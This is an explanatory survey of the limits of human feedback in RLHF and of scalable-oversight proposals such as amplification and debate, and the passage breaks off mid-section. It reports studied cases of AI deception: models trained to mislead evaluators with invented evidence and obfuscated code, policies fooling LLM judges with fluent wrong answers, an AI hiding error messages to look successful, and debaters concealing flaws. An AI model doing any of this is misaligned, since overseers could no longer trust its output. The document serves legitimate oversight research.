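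## When do people's comparisons stop tracking quality?

A first check on the human judgement that RLHF relies on is to ask several people to compare the same answers.

### How often raters agree

In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts independently compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two of them made the same choice 71.4% of the time, and they agreed more about law and science than about the arts and daily life. For general questions, *TaP* (2025) reports agreement of nearly 80%, above the 60–75% it gives for comparison. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation, and all five gave the same label only about 25% of the time.

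People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. They did so 74% of the time when they had first called that answer much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. So some of the disagreement between people is probably random error rather than a difference in taste.

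Agreement doesn't show that the raters are right. If two experts are each right with probability *p*, independently, they agree with probability

*p*² + (1 − *p*)².

An agreement rate of 71.4% fits experts who are right 17% of the time as well as it fits experts who are right 83% of the time. Experts who all make the same mistake agree even more often. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) warns that raters who work under the same conditions may share a bias that agreement-based quality checks would not remove.

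Researchers need answers of known quality to measure whether people's comparisons are correct. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) told a language model to write legal documents at three levels of quality, then asked 51 lawyers to compare them. Individual lawyers picked the higher-level document 66.9% of the time. But when the researchers pooled the judgements, about 17 for each comparison, the order closely matched the intended one, with an average rank correlation of 0.91 (1 is a perfect match). Most of the lawyers' mistakes seem to have cancelled out, as Condorcet's calculation predicts.

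However, pooling laypeople's judgments doesn't bring them in line with experts' judgments. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) measures agreement between ratings of emotional-support answers on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When rating how well an answer soothed the user, two experts had an agreement of 0.80, while the average lay rating and the average expert rating had an agreement of only 0.53.

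### More approval without more accuracy

These figures mostly describe answers from models not trained to please those particular raters. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared people's judgements of model answers before and after such training.

In the reading task, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which option was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), so few people could have read one carefully in that time. In the programming task, ten computer science and electronic engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. The researchers sampled 250 questions for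 each task. They didn't tell evaluators whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

The researchers trained the reading model with two reward models. One imitated people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other imitated the preferences of users on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For programming, the reward depended on whether a program passed the two simplest tests in the dataset, because people in a pilot study usually wrote only two or three simple tests.

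| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators approved, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time.

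The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote more tangled programs. Evaluators found them hard to read, so they judged them mainly by running tests. One of these programs passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the tests in the full dataset. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, yet its mistake was easier to spot. Evaluators put at least as much effort into judging programs written after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on each one.

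Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with the training. The software cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passages. In a rerun of the original code, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

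Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward, a newer language model and full passages for both models. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages short again, it learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model, for which the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

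Wen and colleagues replied to critics that they had limited the information deliberately, since hurried people don't check everything either. The critique doesn't change the finding that evaluators approved more wrong answers. But a model that can't see the passage, trained on a reward that can't depend on it, can improve little except how convincing it sounds. The reading experiment shows what can happen when a reward can't track the truth, but it doesn't show how often ordinary RLHF has this effect.

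### Length, confidence and agreement

Raters may favour some features of an answer even when they add nothing to its quality. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) collected 26,804 comparisons of medical answers from more than 736 clinicians, who also scored the answers for accuracy and harmlessness. The preferred answers were systematically longer than the rejected ones, but about 50% of the long answers failed on accuracy, compared with 24% of the short ones. Difficult cases that needed longer answers may explain part of that gap.

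Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety, but some of their figures support a milder conclusion. Clinicians preferred an answer they had scored as less accurate in only 2.1% of the 5,168 comparisons with complete data. In another 37%, they had scored both answers as equally accurate, so they must have chosen for some other reason. Length, clarity and completeness together predicted their choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did. A clinician may sensibly prefer the clearer of two accurate answers, but a reward model trained on such choices could learn to score longer answers higher even when the extra length doesn't improve them.

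To test the effect of length, Yang and colleagues rewrote the lower-quality legal document in each pair to reverse which one was longer, then asked lawyers to compare 300 of the new pairs. They estimate that about two thirds of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length, so without the difference in length the lawyers would have been much closer to guessing. The association with length may not all be bias, because a good legal analysis often has to cover more exceptions.

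Wen and colleagues cite research from 2023 in which people overlooked flaws in answers that sounded assertive. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* cites an analysis of existing human comparisons by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) examines how training magnifies this last bias. Suppose that 60% of the time, raters choose an answer that agrees with the user over an equally good one that doesn't. Under the Bradley–Terry model, agreement then adds ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 to the reward. RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. The best policy under that penalty weights each answer's original probability by exp(η*R*), where *R* is the answer's reward and η is larger when the penalty is weaker. A model that originally agreed with users half the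 time would agree 60% of the time at η = 1, 88% at η = 5 and 98% at η = 10.

The paper's remedy is to change the training so that agreement cannot rise, while keeping the policy as close as possible to what ordinary RLHF would produce. Like Horter and colleagues' reweighting of biased comparisons, this remedy requires knowing in advance which bias to look for.

### Why rare mistakes matter

Training can also magnify a mistake that raters hardly ever make. Imagine a rater who scores 99% of a model's answers correctly, on a scale from 0 to 9. The other 1% are worthless but so persuasive that the rater gives them 10. If the genuine scores are spread evenly and the model submits whichever of its attempts the rater likes best, the averages are:

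| Attempts | Rater's score for the winner | True quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 8.4 | 7.4 |
| 100 | 9.6 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 0.0 |

When a rater scores ten attempts, choosing the highest-scored one mostly yields better answers, but with a thousand attempts it almost certainly yields a persuasive fake. The rater's error rate is 1% in both cases, and the scores of the chosen answers only rise.

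Researchers call this overoptimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it with a large reward model in place of human raters. They treated its scores as the truth, used it to label up to 90,000 comparisons, and trained smaller reward models on the labels. Then they optimised language models against the smaller reward models and watched the true score. In both methods they tried, it rose at first and later fell:

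*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*) for choosing the best of *n* answers, and

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β ln *d*) for reinforcement learning.

Here *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised and original policies, and α and β are constants fitted to each experiment. In the first formula, the true score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted this formula with up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then predicted the results for 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the decline in the true score.

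Random errors alone need not cause a fall. If quality and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution, the expected quality of an answer with score *x* is

average quality + (*x* − average score) × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

When the two variances are equal, half of an unusually high score comes from quality and half from luck. The best of 100 answers would be about 1.8 standard deviations better than average, but its score would suggest twice that. Quality still rises with the score, so the fall in quality that Gao and colleagues observed must have some other cause, such as rare large errors like the persuasive fakes.

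Methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, also overoptimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that correcting for length didn't solve the problem and might make it worse.

More comparisons do help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable improvement grows roughly in proportion to

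√min(ln *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the divergence that the training allows. The formula fitted their experiments closely, with up to 300,000 comparisons. If *K* is large enough not to matter, going from a thousand comparisons to a million increases the improvement by only about 41%. Doubling it would take a trillion. If *K* grows faster than ln *M*, the policy risks optimising for errors in the reward model.

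Both studies treat the large reward model's scores as the truth, and the second adds only random noise to the choices based on those scores. They therefore measure how far a trained reward model departs from its raters, but not the raters' own errors. If raters prefer long answers, a reward model trained on more of their comparisons will learn that preference more accurately.

### What determines how quickly a judge is fooled?

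In October 2026, Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, studied policies that train against a judge's verdicts directly. Two small language models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, practised school mathematics problems. Another language model judged whether each solution was right, without seeing the correct answer. These are some of the results for the smaller policy after 150 training steps:

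| Judge | Solutions accepted, before and after | Solutions that were right, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 1 billion parameters | 62%, 100% | 33%, 2% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 68%, 100% | 33%, 9% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 57%, 91% | 33%, 25% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 47%, 58% | 33%, 33% |

The wrong solutions that the judges accepted were fluent. In one, the larger policy set out every step of a problem correctly, then added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41, and the largest Qwen judge accepted the solution.

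When Wang rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, the larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points, whereas it had made no clear gain under any judge. The smaller policy made no clear gain even when rewarded for correct answers, so the judges may not have caused its failure to improve, but its accuracy didn't collapse under those rewards.

How quickly a policy learns to fool its judge may depend on how far ahead of the policy the judge is, or on the judge's own skill. The 3-billion judge was further ahead of the small policy than the 7-billion judge was of the larger one, so if the lead were what mattered, the 3-billion judge should have taken at least as long to fool. Instead, the small policy fooled its judge about 3.5 times sooner. Wang counted a judge as fooled once its rate of accepting wrong answers had risen halfway from its starting level to 100%.

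Judges that were better at telling right from wrong before training were fooled less in the end. The correlation was −0.69 across twelve pairings of policy and judge, which are too few to decide between the theories. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge did much worse than the Qwen judge of the same size, so size alone didn't keep a judge from being fooled.

Nearly all the judges were at least as large as the policy, but people may have to judge an AI that is better at the task than they are. The only smaller judge solved about as many problems as the policy it judged. Wang cites a study by Kenton and colleagues in which the judge was weaker than the policy, and weakening the judge further made the policy exploit it sooner.

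### When the rater sees only part of what happened

A rater who is unbiased and reasons correctly can still reward bad behaviour because they can't see all of it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of an AI that installs software and can hide error messages from the user.

Suppose a successful installation is worth 5 to the user, a failure with an error message −1, and a failure with the message hidden −3, because the user won't know to fix it. A rater who sees no error message thinks there is an 80% chance that the installation worked. They value what they see at

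0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−3) = 3.4.

If the installation fails, the AI scores 3.4 by hiding the error and −1 by showing it. Hiding the error scores higher whenever the rater thinks success is more than 25% likely. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the AI makes its work look better than it is.

A suspicious rater creates a different problem. A rater who puts the chance of success at 20% values a clean screen at −1.4, even when the installation has worked. The AI can then score higher by filling the screen with detailed logs that prove its success. If having to read the logs lowers the value to the user by 1, the AI scores 4 for an outcome worth 4, although a quiet installation would have been worth 5. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification.

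They prove that at least one of these problems must occur if RLHF finds a policy that looks best to the rater but isn't actually the best, provided that what happened fully determines what the rater sees. The argument starts from the fact that a rater's error is either an overestimate or an underestimate. On average,

apparent value − true value = overestimate − underestimate.

The policy that RLHF finds has at least as high an apparent value as the truly best policy, but a lower true value. Apparent value minus true value is therefore larger for the RLHF policy. This means that people either overestimate the RLHF policy more, which is called deceptive inflation, or underestimate it less, which is called overjustification because the AI has given up true value to look better.

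An AI that knew what the rater believed could interpret the comparisons correctly and sometimes recover the user's real goal. Lang and colleagues show that in other cases, even unlimited comparisons would fit several different goals. They assume the rater follows the Boltzmann formula and knows exactly what each outcome is worth, so real raters could do worse.

### Is judging easier than doing?

The case for relying on human judgement is that checking work often takes less skill than producing it. A hard sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check that each of the finished grid's 27 rows, columns and boxes contains the digits 1 to 9. In the backflip experiment, judging a backflip also took less skill than producing one.

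Language models show the same advantage when they have a correct answer to check against. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave small models the correct answers and asked them to mark other models' solutions. The best judges were right 92–97% of the time in mathematics, where they could often compare two numbers. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, they were right only 76–80% of the time.

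Without an answer key, judging solutions quickly can be less accurate than doing the task and comparing answers. Wang's smallest judge could solve 58.5% of the mathematics problems itself, and it scored a right solution above a wrong one about 70% of the time. If it had solved each problem, accepted only solutions that matched its own, and guessed when it couldn't tell two solutions apart, it would have ranked them correctly about 79% of the time (58.5% plus half of the remaining 41.5%). The comparison is a little unfair because the judge had to answer yes or no without any working, but people who rate answers in a hurry are in a similar position.

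Yang and colleagues' study of lawyers provides evidence for a narrower claim, that comparing is easier than scoring. The lawyers took a median of 1.9 minutes to compare two documents and 4.7 minutes to score one against a list of criteria. They also identified the better document more often when comparing (66.9% of the time) than when scoring (54.2%). But they didn't write any documents, so the study doesn't show whether they judge legal work better than they produce it.

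Programming falls between these cases. Running a program is easier than writing one, and a single failed test proves it wrong. But a program can pass a few tests and still be wrong, and Wen and colleagues' evaluators approved many programs that would have failed more thorough tests. They might have done better with more time or with help from a second AI that looked for mistakes, as in debate.

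## How could a person oversee work that they could not do?

A person who cannot judge a whole piece of work may still be able to judge a small part of it. Few people could say which of two designs for a city's transport system is better, but many could say which one offers shorter waits on a particular bus route. Iterated amplification and debate are two proposals in which AI systems do most of the work of building a judgement of the whole from small judgements like these.

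### Splitting a question into parts

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) introduced iterated amplification for tasks "beyond human scale", which no single person can do or judge. Their example is comparing two designs for a transport system. A person might ask several copies of an AI to compare the designs' costs, usefulness and risks. The question about cost splits further into construction, maintenance and so on. The person then decides how to weigh the answers, such as how much money a more reliable service is worth.

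Training repeats four steps:

1. A person splits a question into smaller ones.
2. Copies of the current AI answer the smaller questions.
3. The person combines these answers into an answer to the original question.
4. Training adjusts the AI to give that answer directly, without the splitting.

At first the AI answers at random, so it can learn only from questions that the person answers unaided. Once it has learned those, the person can use its answers to answer slightly harder questions, which the AI then learns. If every question splits into three simpler ones and the AI masters one more level in each round, after ten rounds one of its answers replaces 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, of the person's simplest answers.

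The AI can exceed the person because it imitates a person coordinating several copies of the AI. This requires the team to do better than one copy alone, which Christiano and colleagues call the key assumption. The team doesn't have to be efficient, because even if ten copies do only 10% better than one, the AI still has something better to imitate. The method also assumes that people seldom make mistakes when they split questions, answer the simplest ones and combine the results.

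The researchers tested the training loop on five kinds of puzzle, with a program in place of the person. In one, a rule gives each of 64 squares a next square, and the AI must find where a counter ends up after, say, 40 moves. The program asks the AI where the counter is after 20 moves, then where a counter starting from there ends up after 20 more. The program can look up a single move itself. Other puzzles involved finding the shortest route through a network and working out the value of a variable from a chain of definitions.

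The AI learned all five tasks almost as quickly as one trained directly on correct answers, with about twice as much computation per question. Direct training needed tens of millions of correct answers, whereas amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program that split the questions. The experiments show that the loop can work when the splitting is perfect, but not whether people can split up interesting real tasks, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge.

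The research organisation Ought (2018) studied that question as factored cognition, which means dividing difficult thinking into small pieces for people who don't know the larger task. In a later experiment, Ought (2020) had people evaluate short arguments for claims about film reviews. Each participant saw one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps. People who judged a claim without breaking it into steps did no better than chance at telling true claims from false ones. Step-by-step evaluation did better than chance, whether the arguments had one level of steps or two, but it caught only some of the invalid arguments. Ought described the analysis as exploratory and warned of limitations in the method.

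Working in small pieces also means spending time catching up on what others have done. In relay programming, an informal game, each player spends about ten minutes on a hard programming problem and then hands it on. One player sometimes needed the whole ten minutes to read what others had tried, and made the most progress when the notes contained a clear next step.

### A hundred steps at 99%

Small errors in the steps can add up to a large error in the conclusion. If a conclusion needs 100 steps, and a person gets each one right 99% of the time, independently, the chance that all of them are right is

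0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

| Each step right | All of 10 steps right | All of 100 steps right | All of 1,000 steps right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | almost never |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Amplification quickly produces long chains. If every question splits in two, six levels of splitting involve 127 questions, and if each has a 99% chance of being answered correctly, all of them will be right 28% of the time. Christiano and colleagues saw a mild version of this in the counter puzzle, where accuracy fell slightly with each extra level because one right answer required several right answers from the level below.

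Catching errors makes a long task much more likely to succeed. A person who judges each step with a 1% error rate gets all 100 steps of a task right 37% of the time. If three such people judge each step independently and the majority decides, the error rate per step drops to 0.03%, and all 100 steps are right 97% of the time. If all three make mistakes on the same steps, the chance of success stays at 37%.

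The calculation also assumes that every step must be right for the conclusion to be right. But someone comparing two transport systems could get several costs wrong and still choose the better design. How much error an argument can tolerate matters just as much in debate.

### Following one line of argument

Amplification relies on a person to think of useful sub-questions. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed leaving that to the AIs. Two AI debaters each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which debater gave the most useful true information, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. Both may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood.

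Suppose the question is where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that express passport service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, Bob wins the debate.

A full list of the reasons for and against every destination would be too long to read, but the debate covers only a single line of argument, because each debater only has to find one point on which the other is wrong. Alice can't switch from Alaska to Hawaii without conceding that Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska.

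In this way a judge can settle a question that depends on a calculation they could never carry out. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting primes. There are 78,498 primes below one million, but suppose Alice claims 78,499. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range, and if her two figures add up to her total, at least one of them is wrong. Bob picks the wrong half, Alice splits it again, and after about 20 rounds they are arguing over a single number. The judge only has to check some additions and whether that number is prime. If Alice had given the true count, Bob would have had no wrong half to pick.

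Their main theorem extends this to a class of problems called PSPACE. Computer scientists usually count a method as efficient if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question. PSPACE contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows in this moderate way, even if the running time is astronomical. One of them is deciding who would win a Go-like game of limited length if both sides played perfectly. For every problem in PSPACE, there is an efficient judge for whom perfect play by the debaters leads to the right answer. In symbols, Alice can win the debate about a question *q* if

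∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1.

Alice can win the debate if she has an opening statement *x*₀ such that, whatever Bob replies (*x*₁), she has a further reply (*x*₂), and so on until the judge *H* decides for her. If an AI only presents a solution for the judge to check, as in ordinary RLHF, the judge can oversee problems in the complexity class NP, whose solutions are short enough to check directly.

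Like debate, amplification can in theory solve any problem in PSPACE, by repeatedly splitting it into parts. But debate still works when no human could find the decisive point, as long as a human can judge that point once a debater raises it.

The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge is an algorithm rather than a human, so Irving and colleagues treat it as an analogy. Their practical case for debate rests on the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar's story must hold up wherever the opponent probes it, so the opponent needs to find only one flaw. Irving and colleagues say experiments must determine where this premise is true.

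Debate could fail because of the judge. People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, so a true statement may not persuade them. Some conclusions rest on many pieces of weak evidence, and a debate that narrows to one piece may give the judge a poor idea of their combined weight. The last step of a debate may also involve ideas the judge has never met. For example, a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long might come down to whether one statement about "forgetful functors" follows from three others. A judge with some training in mathematics could check the form of that inference without knowing what a functor is, but might miss a subtle flaw in it.

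### When neither side can find the flaw

The premise can also fail because of the debaters. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe "obfuscated arguments", in which both debaters know the conclusion is false but neither can find the faulty step.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test can show that a number isn't prime without revealing its factors, and nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to factor a number like this one. Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. She divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into a million ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of her million claims is false. Bob has run the test, so he knows there is a false claim, but he can only guess which one it is, and if he guesses wrong, the claim he challenges will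 turn out to be true.

A judge might learn to distrust arguments like this, and Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular example to defeat debate. They were more concerned when people debated physics problems about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string, because it seemed possible to build an obfuscated argument for every question they studied.

A debater with a wrong answer can hide the mistake in a long chain of claims. The debater starts with a related claim that would probably be true if the answer were right, and that has about an even chance of being true even if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that this claim is true and implies the answer, then supports it in the same way with another claim. If the claims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all false is only about one in a thousand. By then the debater has almost certainly reached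 a true claim that is safe to defend, and the mistake is in an earlier step.

An honest argument can look much like an obfuscated one. In both cases, one debater says the argument is sound, the other says there must be a mistake somewhere, and almost every step that the judge checks is correct. One honest argument ran to about 30 claims before it was half written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side on a single claim.

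Checking an argument's steps at random helps most when the conclusion can survive a few errors. If one flaw among 1,000 steps is enough to invalidate the conclusion, a judge has to check 900 steps for a 90% chance of finding it. If the conclusion fails only when at least 100 steps are wrong, 22 random checks give the same chance of finding an error. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can establish only conclusions whose arguments are small or can tolerate some wrong steps, and they doubt that many important decisions have such arguments. An expert may be justifiably 90% sure of something from long experience but unable to give reasons that a layperson could check. Barnes and Christiano expect amplification to have the same weakness, since a person can split a question into parts that the AI doesn't know how to answer.

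### Writing out the whole argument

One reply is to make Alice write out every step of her argument. Bob points to a step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves that an honest debater can then win with little more work than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Alice's case that RSA-2048 is prime fails because she would have to write out a check of some 10³⁰⁸ possible factors. If she wrote a shorter argument, Bob could find the bad step.

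In their example, an AI reviews the evidence on whether caffeine helps university students learn. It must leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, which is a matter of judgement. For each study, Alice estimates how likely a person is to say it has such a flaw. If she says 75% and Bob objects, human raters look at that one study, and Alice wins if about three quarters of them see the flaw.

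The proof covers only arguments that a person could have checked in full, given enough time. It also requires that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately, and that small changes in those judgements don't affect the conclusion too much. A number *K* measures this sensitivity. If the probability of each judgement shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final answer must shift by less than *K*δ. For a chain of 100 steps that must all succeed, *K* is around 100.

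The number of human judgements grows with the square of *K* but not with the length of the argument. Even when *K* is 1, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million judgements of the disputed step. In this model, human judgement also defines what counts as correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether their results would hold if people were wrong about some questions.

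### Asking only for probabilities

Writing everything out removes much of debate's appeal, because the debaters can no longer leave the undisputed parts of a huge argument unexplored. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a debate over a long change to a program. The dispute might narrow to one function, then to one line, then to which version of a library the system uses, which a judge can look up. The paper's method keeps this narrowing but makes Bob's task easier. He only has to estimate how likely each of Alice's claims is to be true, rather than find the false one. Alice then picks a claim, says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and breaks that claim into further claims. In the last round, a human judgement settles the matter. Alice gains points in proportion to Bob's error if she has the direction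 right, and loses points if she has it wrong.

Suppose that Alice supports a false conclusion with ten claims, one of which is false, and that neither debater knows which. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one at random and says that 90% is too low, her average gain is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

She gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, so on average she gains nothing by hiding the flaw from both sides. If she knew where the flaw was, she could gain 0.9 by saying that Bob's estimate for that claim was too high, but that would expose the flaw in her own argument.

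Bob can use the same tactic against an honest argument. If all ten claims are true and the conclusion needs every one of them, he can still give each a 90% chance. Treated as independent, the ten claims would then make the conclusion only 35% likely, yet Alice gains just 0.1 by correcting one of them. To deal with this, the protocol requires arguments to be stable. Suppose that each claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong. An argument is ρ-stable if

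P(conclusion changes) ≤ ρε,

whatever pattern the mistakes follow.

The paper gives the example of a drug that two thirds of studies support. Overturning that majority would require discrediting a quarter of the favourable studies. If a random quarter of them failed, each would have a 25% chance of being wrong and the conclusion would be certain to change, so ρ is 4. For an argument that needs all 100 of its steps, ρ is 100. If exactly one step, chosen at random, failed each time, each step would be right 99% of the time but the conclusion would never be right. With independent errors the conclusion would be right 37% of the time, but the definition of ρ has to allow for the worse case.

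An honest Alice can expect to come out ahead if her argument is stable and she can correctly answer every claim the debate might reach. If her argument is fragile, Bob can beat it even when it is correct. A dishonest Alice gains almost nothing on average from a false conclusion, whether or not her argument is stable. The protocol therefore fails by rejecting good arguments rather than accepting bad ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a proof checker could handle mathematical claims, which often need every step, and debate could handle conclusions that rest on many pieces of evidence. The case for a piece of program code is stable if it rests on enough tests to survive doubts about any one of them.

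The guarantee concerns average rewards over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular one. It establishes that a good enough Bob exists, but not that training will find him. The proof constructs Bob by a procedure that nobody could run, because it needs the correct answers at every stage. The bound on his effort grows about eightfold with each extra claim that Alice may make in a round, or by a factor of roughly a billion for ten claims. In a revision dated July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in the main theorem caused by their original definition of stability.

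### How little the judge has to read

Human time is expensive, so it matters how much of a debate the judge must look at. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count the bits, the individual zeros and ones. They treat a computation as a network of gates, each of which combines two bits into a third. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one whose output, he says, doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads which gate Bob named, then its two inputs and its output. For a network of *s* gates, this takes at most

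log₂ *s* + 3

bits. That is about 23 bits for a million gates and 43 for a trillion, and all but three of them just identify the gate.

They also prove that this is close to the minimum. If an answer depends on every bit of a question that is *n* bits long, the judge must read at least log₂ *n* bits, or about 20 for a million-bit question. For any problem that an efficient judge can settle by debate, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to log *n*. So the amount the judge must read grows very slowly as questions get longer, even for problems that would take an astronomical time to solve directly.

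This result assumes that the judge is a machine that reads every bit correctly and always applies the rule, and that the debaters again have unlimited computing power. A person who misread each bit 1% of the time would read all 23 correctly in 79% of debates. Repeating the debate with other judges would correct random errors like these.

A mistake that judges share does more harm in a debate than in an ordinary inspection. Suppose Alice's argument has 100 correct steps, and people reliably mistake one of them for an error. An inspector who checked a random step would pick that one only one time in a hundred, but a dishonest Bob who knew about it could point to it every time. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites theoretical work by Voudouris and colleagues, which found that systematic errors by judges could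 let dishonest debaters win. Voudouris and colleagues suggest juries of diverse judges, which would help only if most jurors didn't make the same mistake.

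## Do judges reach the truth in actual debates?

The proofs about debate mostly assume a judge who applies a rule correctly every time. Real judges have prior beliefs and limited patience, so researchers also test debate on questions with known answers.

Studies of debate usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. In most of these studies, the adviser has to defend the right answer half the time and a wrong one the other half, so a judge who always believed the adviser would be right 50% of the time.

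### Early experiments, 2022 to 2024

The first experiments found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) showed people one argument for each of two answers to a question about a long text that they had little time to scan. The arguments didn't make people more accurate. The same group then added counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). Judges who read the arguments on both sides were right 72% of the time, and those who saw only the supporting quotations were right 75% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

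Debate did better when judges couldn't read the text themselves. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) recruited 19 people, most of them student debaters, to argue about science fiction stories that only the debaters had read. Debaters could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, and the debates were about a third shorter.

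The judges' mistakes suggest that greater skill at arguing would reduce mistakes in debate but increase them in consultancy. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or quotation, which a better debater would do less often. In consultancy, 52% of the mistakes came from a consultant obscuring the relevant evidence, which a better consultant would do more often. When GPT-4 did the arguing, Michael and colleagues found no difference between debate and consultancy, perhaps because it was not yet good enough at either role.

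A judge who can't see the story learns a lot just from the quotations. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal argue in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that some of the gain in these experiments may therefore come from finding evidence rather than from exposing bad reasoning. Results were mixed when nothing was hidden from the judge. Carro and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

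AI judges also tended to trust a lone adviser, called a consultant, too much. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), GPT-4-Turbo agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time. The researchers had to retrain the judge on human verdicts to make the comparison fair.

### People who start with the wrong belief

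Carro and colleagues tested whether debate can correct people who are already mistaken. They asked 507 people, recruited online, about ten scientific and technological developments that few non-specialists know well. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s limited an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. Someone who believes that supersonic aircraft have never existed will tend to choose the second answer, which is false. In each version of the experiment, about half the participants held a mistaken general belief of this kind.

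Participants chose an answer, read a debate and then chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in three turns of at most 100 words each. Other participants questioned a single consultant instead.

| Procedure | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
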